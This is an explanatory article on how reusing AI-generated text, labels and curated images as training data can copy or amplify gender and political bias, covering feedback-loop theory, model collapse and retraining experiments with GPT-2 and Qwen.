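# Self-reinforcing bias when AI-generated content is reused

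## How AI output gets reused and where its bias comes from

Self-reinforcing bias is a feedback effect in which people or other systems reuse slightly skewed AI output, and the reuse makes the next batch more skewed. The skew may concern gender, politics, dialect or anything else that a system can favour or neglect. Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, described the loop for decision systems: a hiring model learns from a company's past decisions, its recommendations shape the next decisions, and the next model learns from those. In their toy model, bias stays constant if the amplification rate is 1 and compounds with each pass through the loop if the rate is higher. They take the rate to be typically above 1, but whether and when this is true is the main point in dispute.

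Systems that generate text or images add a shorter feedback loop, because their output is the same kind of material they were trained on and can be used directly as training data. A convenient example is the short professional biography, the paragraph on a company website that opens with a name and a job. Researchers have large collections of these biographies, recruiters read them, and in English they mark gender in almost every sentence.

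### How a model writes a biography

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, it processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Given any opening, the trained model produces a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. To write, the software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

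Those lists depend on who the sentence is about. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) maps how Apertus-8B-Base, a model that has only been pre-trained, continues a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become. After names such as Lisa and Mary, much of the probability goes to caring, assisting and teaching jobs, with "nurse" at about 18%. After names such as Robert and Michael, a branch beginning with "professional" has a similar share and leads to jobs such as soccer player. Sampling from these lists a few thousand times would produce a population of imaginary graduates with a marked gender pattern, even though no single sentence would look wrong.

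Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers, while in preference tuning it learns from pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. Synthetic data is model output (text, images, labels, records) that someone uses in place of, or beside, data from people. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distinction between the two is blurred, because people design the prompts and pick the results.

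### Three sources of bias

If a developer uses a model to write ten thousand biographies of nurses, surgeons and carpenters, some of the bias in them comes from assumptions the developer made beforehand.

The most obvious source of bias is the prompt. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compares career essays that a model wrote under a deliberately biased prompt and under a neutral one. The essays scored 0.740 under the biased prompt and 0.351 under the neutral one on a measure of how often the occupation matched the stereotype for the subject's gender. But even under the neutral prompt, the model favored male-typed occupations, giving them to 67.5% of the women and 67.5% of the men. The language of the prompt also matters. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports a wider gender disparity across professions with Persian prompts than with English ones.

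The choice of categories and filters can also introduce bias. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the best-known collection of real biographies from a public archive of web pages. They kept lines that opened with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, restricted the set to 28 frequent occupations, and used pronouns to classify people as male or female. The resulting 397,340 biographies leave out anyone whose page used another formula or who fits neither gender category, as they acknowledge. A developer must also decide what counts as a good sample. When Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) generated biographies from this collection in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, they chose the settings that best combined resemblance to human text with a varied vocabulary. Those criteria are sensible, but neither measures who gets which job. Outside research, the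 standard is often looser. The practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed mostly validated synthetic data by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" it.

The training data are themselves skewed. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, could trace this skew because the developers of OLMo, an open language model, published its whole pre-training corpus. Of 220 occupations, only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The paper's summary score is the average distance of the gender split from an even one, so 0 means parity in every occupation and 0.5 means only one gender appears in each. The corpus scored 0.25, equivalent to a typical split of 75 to 25, and the pre-trained model's text scored 0.35, or about 85 to 15. Women were scarcer in the corpus than in the US workforce, and scarcer in the model's text than in the corpus.

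That extra step points to how a model turns what it has learned into output. Part of this process is decoding, the rule for choosing tokens. Most software has a setting called temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering τ favors the likelier tokens, so a mild bias can become a strong one in the output without any change to the model. Suppose a model continues a nurse's biography with "she" 60% of the time and "he" 40% at τ = 1. The share of "she" rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and 88% at τ = 0.2, and if the software always picks the likeliest token, it reaches 100%.

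Measured effects are smaller than this arithmetic predicts. Thaler and colleagues tried four decoding settings over more than three million responses and found that decoding and prompt type explained under 3% of the variation in gender. But in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that each rise of about 0.3 in temperature cut the odds of a female character by 29% in the newer OLMo 3. They tested temperatures as low as 0.2, where the arithmetic predicts a stronger effect, while Thaler's group stopped at 0.7.

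The other part of the mechanism is tuning towards approved answers, which in this case pushed the other way, towards female characters. Gadhia and colleagues asked the model, at four successive stages of training, for a short account of a worker, giving the worker's occupation and education but not their gender. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after a last stage of training on tasks that a computer can check. If the pre-trained model had written about women half the time, the later stages would have done so 70%, 73% and 76% of the time. The margins of error for these three stages overlap, so the evidence for a shift away from the pre-trained model is stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them. The fine-tuning data do not explain the shift,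 since female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and mentions of the 15 occupations under study were mostly male.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found the same tilt towards women in ten models that wrote stories about 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. They suspect that tuning causes the tilt, because GPT-2 XL, an older model without it, wrote male protagonists 82% of the time. That comparison is weak, since GPT-2 XL also differs from later models in size, age and training text. The stage-by-stage record from OLMo 3 is much better evidence. Thaler's group offers a possible explanation of how tuning has this effect. In the preference data for the first OLMo, the approved answers had a smaller male skew than the rejected ones (an imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%), so training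 that favours the approved answers could push a model past balance and towards women.

None of this removed the stereotype. In all ten of Chen's models, the ranking of jobs from most male to most female followed people's stereotypes more closely than it followed labour statistics. Women appeared more often across jobs, but carpenters were still portrayed as men. A single score may also not show which gender an imbalance favours. Thaler's fully tuned model scored 0.25, the same as the original corpus, although the imbalance was now mostly in favour of women.

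### Four routes of reuse

In 2024 Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 specialists in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. They found AI-generated material in use at nearly every stage of development. Three of the four routes below appear in their interviews, and the fourth is through people who read AI output.

The ten thousand biographies may become training data, and any gender pattern in them then becomes part of the next model's data skew. Practitioners described deliberately using models to write whole corpora, for instance of legal documents or medical records where the real ones are confidential. The biographies also become training data unintentionally when someone posts them on the web and a later crawl collects them.

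A model may also supply labels and scores, which used to be the work of human annotators. For example, it may label a biography with an occupation or grade another model's attempt at a task. Bias can enter this way even when people wrote all the text, because other models learn from the model's judgements as if they were correct. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) has language models guess occupations from real biographies with the names swapped, and reports that their guesses reinforce gender stereotypes.

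AI output can also become input to another system. For example, one model simulates a customer so that developers can test a second model, or summarises a candidate for a tool that ranks applicants. This involves no retraining. The bias passes to the second system through the text and doesn't last beyond the task unless someone stores the result.

Finally, people read the biographies. A student looks at a few before writing one, or a recruiter forms an idea from them of what a surgeon's career looks like. *Contaminated Collaboration* is about how bias passes this way from a model's text into student writing. What these readers then write counts as human data, and later models may learn from it.

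### Measuring a gap between groups

Counting the women in a pile of generated biographies requires no right answer. Labelling does, and for that researchers use measures from the study of fair classification. The commonest in this field is the equal opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in how often a model gives the correct label to people to whom it applies. If a model correctly labels 90% of the biographies of female nurses and 80% of those of male nurses, the gap is 10 points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set the condition for no gap as

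Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1),

where Y is the truth (1 for a nurse), Ŷ is the model's label and A is the group.

Demographic parity instead requires the model to give the label equally often to both groups, regardless of who actually has the occupation. Hardt's group objected that this can rule out a perfect model. If most nurses in the data are women, a labeller that never errs will label more women than men as nurses and so fail. A perfect labeller always has an equal opportunity gap of zero. However, the gap ignores people who wrongly receive the label, whom a stricter condition called equalized odds takes into account, and its reliability depends on accurate records of who is a nurse. To combine the gaps for 28 occupations, Proskurina and colleagues square each one and average the squares. This prevents gaps against men and against women from cancelling out, but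 the result does not show which group was disadvantaged.

### Copied skew and growing skew

If a model learns from biographies in which 88% of nurses are women and then writes biographies with the same share, it has copied a skew. If each new model trained on the previous one's output and did the same, the share would stay at 88% after a hundred rounds, apart from sampling noise, but the amount of text with that skew would keep growing.

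Bias amplification is growth in bias beyond the level in the original data or model, and it can happen in a single pass. OLMo's move from 0.25 to 0.35 is one example. De-Arteaga and colleagues found another in classifiers they trained on real biographies. A simple classifier that looked only at which words were present recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. As a result, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those it identified correctly. A recruiter who relied on this classifier would see a smaller share of women among surgeons than there really is.

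Whether a model appears to amplify bias depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares image generators' output with labour statistics and finds that they often exaggerate the gender imbalance of real occupations, though one of them, Amazon's Nova Canvas, came close to parity. If the training pictures already exaggerated the imbalance, as the text corpus behind OLMo did, a model could produce the same result just by reproducing the imbalance in its training data.

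Bias can grow over rounds only if the output of one round becomes the input of the next. De-Arteaga's group simulated this by letting only the people whom a classifier had labelled correctly enter the following round. With the surgeon figures, the ratio of women to men is multiplied by 54.5/71, or 0.77, each time. If that factor stays fixed, the share of women falls from 14.6% to 11.6%, 9.2% and 7.2% over three rounds. In the simulation, the gap between the groups also widened as the minority shrank, which speeds up the decline. But the simulation includes no new entrants to the profession and no human correction of the classifier. Whether a real loop compounds bias depends on what else enters it at each round, especially fresh human data.

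### Model collapse

Model collapse is a different effect of repeated training on model output, and the most famous. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, defined it as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases, the tails of the distribution. By late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. The main cause is finite sampling. If one nurse in 200 has an unusual career, a random sample of 200 nurses' biographies has a 37% chance of including no such nurse, and a model trained only on that sample has no example of such a career to learn from. Limits on what a model can represent and flaws in how it learns add further error. Schaeffer, Kazdan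 and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, across 28 papers, and argued that the most alarming predictions assume that developers discard all earlier data at every round.

Collapse is a loss of range, whereas bias amplification is movement in a particular direction. They can occur together, since male nurses are among the rare cases that a collapsing model forgets, but they can also occur separately. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that bias can intensify without sampling error, and in the paper's 2025 version, a political lean in GPT-2 kept growing even when the researchers had mitigated collapse. Proskurina and colleagues tested a small model on biographies, training it for one round on its own continuations of human openings. Its summary gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8, but its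 score on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed, from 42.1 to 42.0, so a developer who tracked only general knowledge would have missed the problem.

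## Theory: when a loop amplifies bias and when it stays bounded

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has learned to write about men in 60% of its biographies and that its developer always samples at a temperature of 0.8. Sampling at this temperature multiplies the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of men to women) by 1/0.8, or 1.25. The log-odds rise from 0.405 to 0.507 in the first batch of text, so 62.4% of its biographies are about men. If each new model learns the share in the previous batch exactly and the developer samples from it in the same way, the share reaches 65.3% after two rounds, about 78% after five and 98% after ten. The first round adds only 2.4 points, which a developer who checked a single round could mistake for noise.

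Fresh human text changes where this process ends. Let S(p) be the share of men after sampling at 0.8, and let h be the fraction of each training set that comes from people, who write about men 60% of the time. The share that the next model learns is then

p(t + 1) = 0.6h + (1 − h) S(p(t)).

If half of each training set is fresh human text, the share of men in the training data settles near 63%, where the human text lowers it by as much as the sampling raises it. The model's output is then 66% men. The table gives this training-data share for this and three other ways to run the loop.

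| Training data for each new model | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's text | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% the latest model's text, 10% fresh human text | 73% | 85% | 92% |
| Half the latest model's text, half fresh human text | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| The original human text and every later batch of model text, in equal batches | 64% | 66% | Rises ever more slowly towards 100% |

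At a temperature of 1, the model's output is faithful to what it learned, so the expected share stays at 60% in every round, but the actual share still moves. A batch of 100 biographies typically misses the target by about 5 points, and the next model starts from that result. After ten rounds, the typical deviation is about 15 points with 100 biographies per batch and about 1.5 points with 10,000. This drift has no preferred direction, but without fresh data it eventually produces a model that writes only about men or only about women.

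### How fresh human labels limit amplification

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit of this kind for labels. Their example is a model that tags photographs. Some users accept its tags, others write their own, and the developer later collects all the photographs to train the next version. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with the model's labels to the dataset, and nothing is removed. The bias can be any statistic of the labels, such as the share of cooks tagged as women. The per-round error, δ, is the largest possible difference in this statistic between a model's labels and the data it learned from.

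The limit follows from a simple balance. In the worst case, every model adds δ to the skew of its training data. Let D be the skew of the data beyond the human level. New model labels carry a skew of D + δ and new human labels carry none, so the data stop changing when D = (D + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives D = δk/m. The latest model adds its own δ on top, so its total amplification is at most

δ(m + k)/m.

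If δ is 0.02 and people supply as many new labels as the model does, the bias can grow by at most 4 percentage points, however many rounds follow. With four model labels for every human one, the limit is 10 points. With no new human labels, m is zero and there is no such limit.

The theorem requires a demanding condition that Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration. The error must stay within δ for every mix of labels that the loop might produce, and it must not increase as the dataset grows. One measurement is not enough to establish this. In the biographies example, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 adds 2.4 points when the learned share is 60%, but 5 points when it is 80%. A developer who measured 2.4 points at the start and mixed in half human text would calculate a limit of 4.8 points, but the model's output would rise by 6.1. The correct δ of 5 points gives a limit of 10, and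 the rise stays within it.

Whether δ is small depends largely on how the model chooses a label when it is uncertain. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likelier label calls all of them nurses, while a model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time preserves the original ratio. The second model is right about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first. A developer who selects models on accuracy alone would therefore choose the first, which destabilises the loop.

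In practice the distinction is less sharp, because some image classifiers that always pick the top label still behave like samplers. They fit their training data almost perfectly, including its noise, and so reproduce its proportions. Taori and Hashimoto tested this with five million small images in ten classes, which other researchers had generated with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs. They made half of the images dogs and retrained a classifier over 90 rounds. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both increases were well within the limit, and the classifier's accuracy improved over the same rounds.

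A second test, using photographs of people performing everyday actions, started with a much larger error. In categories where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as female. With δ at 20 points, the formula's upper bound on that share is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the share at all. After 16 rounds, the share had reached 97% when most of the new labels came from the model, and 95% even when half came from humans. In categories with mostly men, the predicted share of men rose.

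The third test compared two decoding methods by having GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, complete sentences. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the likeliest tokens, while beam search looks for the single most probable continuation. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text, a rough sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the calculated limit, but this does not refute the theorem. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which they acknowledge gives too low a value, and they had no guarantee that beam search was calibrated. The formula is therefore unreliable as a forecast when nobody has established calibration. Training the model for five times as long, so that it fitted its data more closely, restored some stability. The average then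 ended at 0.8 quotation marks per text, but the model became far worse at predicting new text.

### Training that pushes along an existing bias

The limit takes the per-round error as given and leaves open why training should add to a bias at all. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that they call bias projection. They treat the model's parameters, θ, as the sum of an unbiased part and a biased part. Fine-tuning changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest. The bias projection coefficient is the component of that gradient along the biased part:

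c = (θ_biased / ‖θ_biased‖) · ∇L(θ).

If c is negative, a step against the gradient lengthens the biased part, and the bias grows. Intuitively, if the neurons that carry a bias also capture patterns that help predict the new data, training strengthens them.

A negative c comes closer to restating amplification than to predicting it, because any step that lengthens the biased part has a negative c, whatever the cause. To predict amplification, a researcher would have to separate the biased part of a network from the rest before training, and the derivation assumes this separation has already been made.

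Their simulation of bias growing without sampling error used Beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. The "pre-trained" model was a curve fitted to 100,000 draws from Beta(3,2), which has a mean of 0.6. They then fitted a new curve to 100,000 draws from the symmetric Beta(2,2), weighting each draw by its density under the pre-trained model. In each later round, they drew a new sample from the latest curve and weighted each draw by its density under that curve. Over ten rounds, the curve moved towards 0.6 and became steadily narrower. When they repeated the procedure without weights, the curve stayed at Beta(2,2).

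The weights produce the entire result. Fitting a sample drawn from a density f, with each point weighted by f, recovers f squared, rescaled. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 also squares the density, so the simulation is a stronger version of the biographies example. The fitted curves can be worked out by hand as Beta(4,3), then Beta(7,5), then Beta(13,9), with means of 0.571, 0.583 and 0.591. The same weights would turn a perfectly balanced starting model into an ever narrower peak at 0.5. The simulation proves that amplification can occur without sampling error. But ordinary fine-tuning gives no extra weight to examples that the model already finds likely. Experiments such as the group's own with GPT-2 can test whether it acts as if it did.

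### Discarding or keeping earlier data

Under replacement, each model learns only from the previous model's output. Under accumulation, the original human data stay in the training set and each round adds a new batch of synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d measurements and is simple enough to solve exactly. The first model learns from T real examples. Each model then produces new answers for the same examples, with random noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from those.

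Earlier work had shown that, under replacement, the error after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

Gerstgrasser's group proved that under accumulation it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the initial error by 100, while accumulation has not even doubled it. The reason is dilution. By round i the newest batch is only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the model by 1/i as much and contributes 1/i² to the squared error. A larger dataset is not enough by itself. If the developer discards the real data but produces ever more synthetic data, the error still grows without limit, although only logarithmically.

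Small language models behaved as the theory predicts. In models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Under replacement, the error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Models that generate molecular structures showed the same contrast between replacement and accumulation. In a chain of face-image models, however, accumulation only slowed the rise in error.

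These results concern error and do not fully carry over to bias. The proof assumes that each round's noise is independent, so errors in different directions partly cancel, but a bias pushes in the same direction every round. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula for the fitted model, the disturbance from round i is divided by i, so a constant bias adds up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. This sum grows slowly but has no upper limit. It reaches 2.9 after ten rounds and 5.2 after a hundred. The full version of Taori and Hashimoto's bound grows in the same way if no new human labels arrive. This is why the share of men in the table reaches only 66% after ten rounds of accumulation but never stops rising. Keeping the old human data greatly slows the growth, but a constant bias stays bounded only with a steady supply of new human data.

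A model can still perform poorly when its error is bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained only on the real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes regularly adding real data as the other main remedy for collapse.

### When badly served users leave

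Fresh human data help only if they keep representing the same people. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when they do not because of performative feedback, in which a deployed model changes the population it later learns from. For example, a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with non-native speakers will lose more of them as users. The next version then has fewer recordings of non-native speech and serves the remaining non-native speakers even worse, a pattern the paper calls disparity amplification.

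Suppose 1,000 people join each of two groups in every round, and users leave with a probability equal to the error rate they experience. A group with a 5% error rate levels off at 20,000 users, and a group with a 20% error rate at 5,000. The training set therefore has a ratio of 4 to 1, even though equal numbers of people join each group. Standard training minimises the average error over all users, so it now favours improving results for the larger group even if they get worse for the smaller one.

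Such a loop can even start out fair. In one example, which used no synthetic data and only correct labels, Hashimoto and colleagues gave a classifier two equal-sized clusters of users and a dividing line that served both well. But the balance was unstable. Once one cluster had a slight advantage, training favoured it further, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the other.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed training with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average error over all populations that resemble the observed one, so that low error for the majority cannot mask high error for a small group. They proved that this controls the minority's error in every round without data on who belongs to which group. In a test with a text autocomplete system, it also improved satisfaction among minority users.

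### People who choose among outputs

Much of the synthetic material online has passed through someone's hands first. The image generator Midjourney, for instance, shows four versions of a picture, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects only the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, asked what happens if developers keep retraining on such selections. They assume that a user sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a score for how much people like it. If K is large, the next model's distribution is

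p(t + 1, x) = p(t, x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current outputs).

In the biographies example, readers might like those of men slightly more, with a difference in r of 0.1. Given one of each, they would pick the man's 52.5% of the time. Each round of selection then adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Starting from an even split, men make up 88% of the biographies after 20 rounds and more than 99% after 50. Selection can therefore skew an even split, whereas low temperature cannot, because it only multiplies the log-odds. Selection can also reverse a skew if readers prefer whichever group is scarce.

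Ferbach's group showed that t rounds of this procedure give the same result as a standard form of preference tuning, which raises the average score while penalising departure from the original model. The weight on that penalty is 1/t, so the original model has less influence with every round. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the developer never sees the scores or the rejected outputs. The average score rises fastest when the outputs vary most in appeal, and in the long run only the highest-scoring kinds of output remain.

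Real data limit this process too. Choosing among K outputs can raise the share of any one kind at most K-fold. If selected synthetic data make up less than 1/K of each training set, these increases cannot compound without limit, and the model stays within a fixed distance of the original distribution. With four versions per prompt, the guarantee holds only if synthetic data are less than a quarter of the mix. Above that level the loop may still be stable, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

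Selection can skew a trait that isn't one of the selection criteria. On CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues kept the images that a classifier labelled with most confidence, whatever the label. The ten classes became more unequal in size over successive rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When they mixed two parts real data with one part selected images, the classes stayed roughly equal. A quality filter on biographies could similarly reduce the share of any group whose careers are harder to score.

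Hostile selection is harder to contain. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulates attackers who choose images to mislead the model, and reports that a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage.

Ferbach's analysis assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without real data, such a loop has many possible end points, each with a single kind of output that users have come to prefer. In one run on CIFAR-10, simulated users started out preferring aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users started out preferring cats, the share of cats rose instead. When real images made up 90% of each training set, both runs stayed close to an even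 mix.

The evidence for lock-in from a small initial advantage is weaker than those runs suggest. The proof covers only loops in which one kind of output already makes up at least three-quarters of the total. The simulated users had a strong preference from the beginning, and it changed by only 1% of the gap per round, so the aeroplane runs mostly repeat the result for fixed tastes. The guarantee of a single stable outcome is also extremely conservative. For users as decisive as those in the experiments, it applies only if less than one part in ten billion of the data is synthetic, although the loop was stable with 10%.

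The composition of the real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when half the data was real and spread evenly over all ten classes, but all four stayed above 8% when only a third was real and that third was chosen to favour the classes at risk.

Selection can also backfire when models learn from one another. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models, each trained partly on the other's output. In a single loop, more selection moves a model towards its users' preferences. When two models are linked, the change also affects the other model's output, which feeds back into the first, and this returning effect can outweigh the original one. Their worked example, which links a text model and an image model, is flawed because, with the numbers they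 chose, any deviation from the supposed resting point grows by a factor of 1.6 with each exchange, so retraining would never settle there. Their CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence. It used two image models, one with simulated users who liked warm colours and the other with simulated users who liked cool ones. Adding selected images for the first model improved its score when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model. At the highest level of exchange tested in that comparison, the same addition lowered the score, because more of the extra images reflected the opposite taste.

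### What the models assume away

All of these results either depend on a supply of data that people produced independently of the model or describe what happens without one. On the open web, nobody knows the ratio of m to k. The human data may not be independent either, since people who read AI-written biographies may imitate them. Taori and Hashimoto's limit depends on the distribution of human labels never changing and on the model not influencing the inputs. If the level of bias in the human data moves towards the model's, the bias can grow further while the calculated amplification stays within its limit.

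The models also repeat the same step in every round. Real developers change the training data, temperature and tuning between versions, and successive steps may push in opposite directions. In the OLMo models, for example, the pre-training text favoured men, and later tuning moved the output towards women. Extrapolating one measured step over ten rounds would misestimate the bias in such a system, and might even get its direction wrong. None of the loops includes a developer who notices and corrects the skew, except those in which the researchers designed the remedy themselves.

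Finally, most of the theory tracks one number at a time, such as the share of men or the error on a test set. That number can stay steady while something else changes. For example, if a developer fixed the share of men at 50% in every round, the share would stay within any limit set on it, but the model could still end up depicting every woman as a nurse.

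## Experiments that retrain language models on their own text

Theory shows that a small per-round bias can grow, but experiments are needed to measure how much bias a real language model adds when trained on its own text. Three research groups have run such experiments, using political news, professional biographies, and news with simulated users. Each group first tuned a model on human writing, then trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the cycle for three to ten rounds.

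### Political news and GPT-2

Wang and colleagues started with 1,518 American news articles from 2012 to 2018, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles and cut each one into blocks of 64 tokens. The model generated the next 64 tokens after each block, and these continuations became the next model's training set. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection, using each outlet's rating as the label, scored the political lean of each generated article. The classifier reached 0.92 out of 1 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false labels.

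Before any tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. Tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. Training on the model's own text then raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round, after which it levelled off. About a third of the total rise came before the model began training on its own text. The centrist share stayed at roughly a third, so by the peak there was almost no left-leaning text.

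When continuing an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, the models also replaced "undocumented" with "illegal" to describe immigrants, and by the fourth round the text was mostly praise for Trump's character. But the first model, which was trained only on human articles, had already made the switch to "illegal".

The result is hard to interpret for three reasons. First, GPT-2 wrote its continuations deterministically, which makes the experiment easy to repeat but also turns a mild bias into a strong one. Second, none of the six training set-ups repeated the rounds on human articles alone, so the effect of synthetic text can't be separated from the effect of training repeatedly on a small set of articles. Third, the text was largely incoherent by the tenth round, while the classifier's good score was measured on human articles.

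Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was overfitting, with 25 passes over the data instead of five, because Taori and Hashimoto's work suggested that a model that fits its data closely also preserves the proportions in that data. This slowed the shift to the right in early rounds but not in later ones, and it made the text worse. The second was to mix a random 10% of the real articles into every round, and the third was to accumulate all earlier data. Both prevented collapse, and by the tenth round the right-leaning share had fallen to 41.9% and 42.7% respectively. An even split among the three labels would be 33%, so some lean remained, but less than before the loop started. Adding 10% human text was less effective in the low-temperature biography example, where it only slowed the drift.

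The evidence that bias can grow without collapse comes from a separate run in which GPT-2 learned only from centrist articles. With 10% of the real articles kept in each round, the text stayed coherent, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues count this as amplification. However, the human articles were all centrist, so the output moved closer to the makeup of the human data without going past it, as it would if the model were just learning that data better.

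The researchers also looked for the two effects inside the network, using 66 versions of GPT-2 from the various runs. For each of 9,216 neurons, they tested whether changes in its weight from one version to the next correlated with changes in the right-leaning share or in text quality. They found 3,243 neurons that tracked bias and 1,033 that tracked quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 363 or so expected by chance if the groups were unrelated, which is consistent with separate mechanisms. These results are only correlations, because the researchers did not alter any neurons to see whether the bias changed. At the 5% significance threshold, about 460 neurons would also pass each test by chance.

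### Biographies and "fairness collapse"

Proskurina and colleagues use the term "fairness collapse" for a loop in which biased associations strengthen before the usual measures of model quality reveal a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 real biographies spread evenly over 28 occupations. They then ran five rounds of training on synthetic biographies, in four versions. In the two seeded versions, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of each training text was still human-written. In the two few-shot versions, it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote an entire new one. One version of each type was recursive, meaning that each round continued training the latest model. In the other, every round started from the same model, and only the text carried over.

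To measure bias, they showed each model about 19,600 unseen real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct occupation and one fixed alternative. They report the square root of the average squared equal opportunity gap, in percentage points. This score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 in the recursive seeded version.

Two occupations account for about two-thirds of the increase in the average squared gap. When the model chose between "attorney" and "paralegal", the gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 20.5 points to 49. When it chose between "nurse" and "physician", the gap in favour of female nurses grew from 9 points to 43. So by the last round, the model misclassified about half or more of the female attorneys as paralegals, and at least 43% of the male nurses as physicians. However, the gap for interior designers narrowed from 30 points to 21, and the gap for fashion models changed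 direction more than once.

The claim that fairness failed first rests partly on perplexity, which improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap widened. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the text it is tested on. But Proskurina's group measured it on each round's own training data, and text from a language model is usually easy for a similar model to predict. A drop in perplexity measured this way does not show that a model still works well. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-2's perplexity fall while its articles turned into nonsense.

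MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is a better measure, and it supports the claim mainly for the first round, when the gap score rose by 2.7 points and MMLU hardly changed. By the third round, MMLU had dropped from 42.1 to 35.5, while the gap score was still at 15.9. The gap score then jumped to 20.4 in the fourth round.

The most useful evidence comes from a control model in the paper's appendix, which was trained repeatedly on the real biographies and never on synthetic ones. After four extra rounds, its MMLU score had fallen to 34.6, nearly as low as the 33.8 that the recursive seeded model reached after four rounds on synthetic text. Most of the loss of general knowledge therefore came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The gap score, however, was 12.6 in the control and 20.4 in the model trained on synthetic text. This difference is much stronger evidence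 that synthetic text increased the bias than the order in which the measures failed is.

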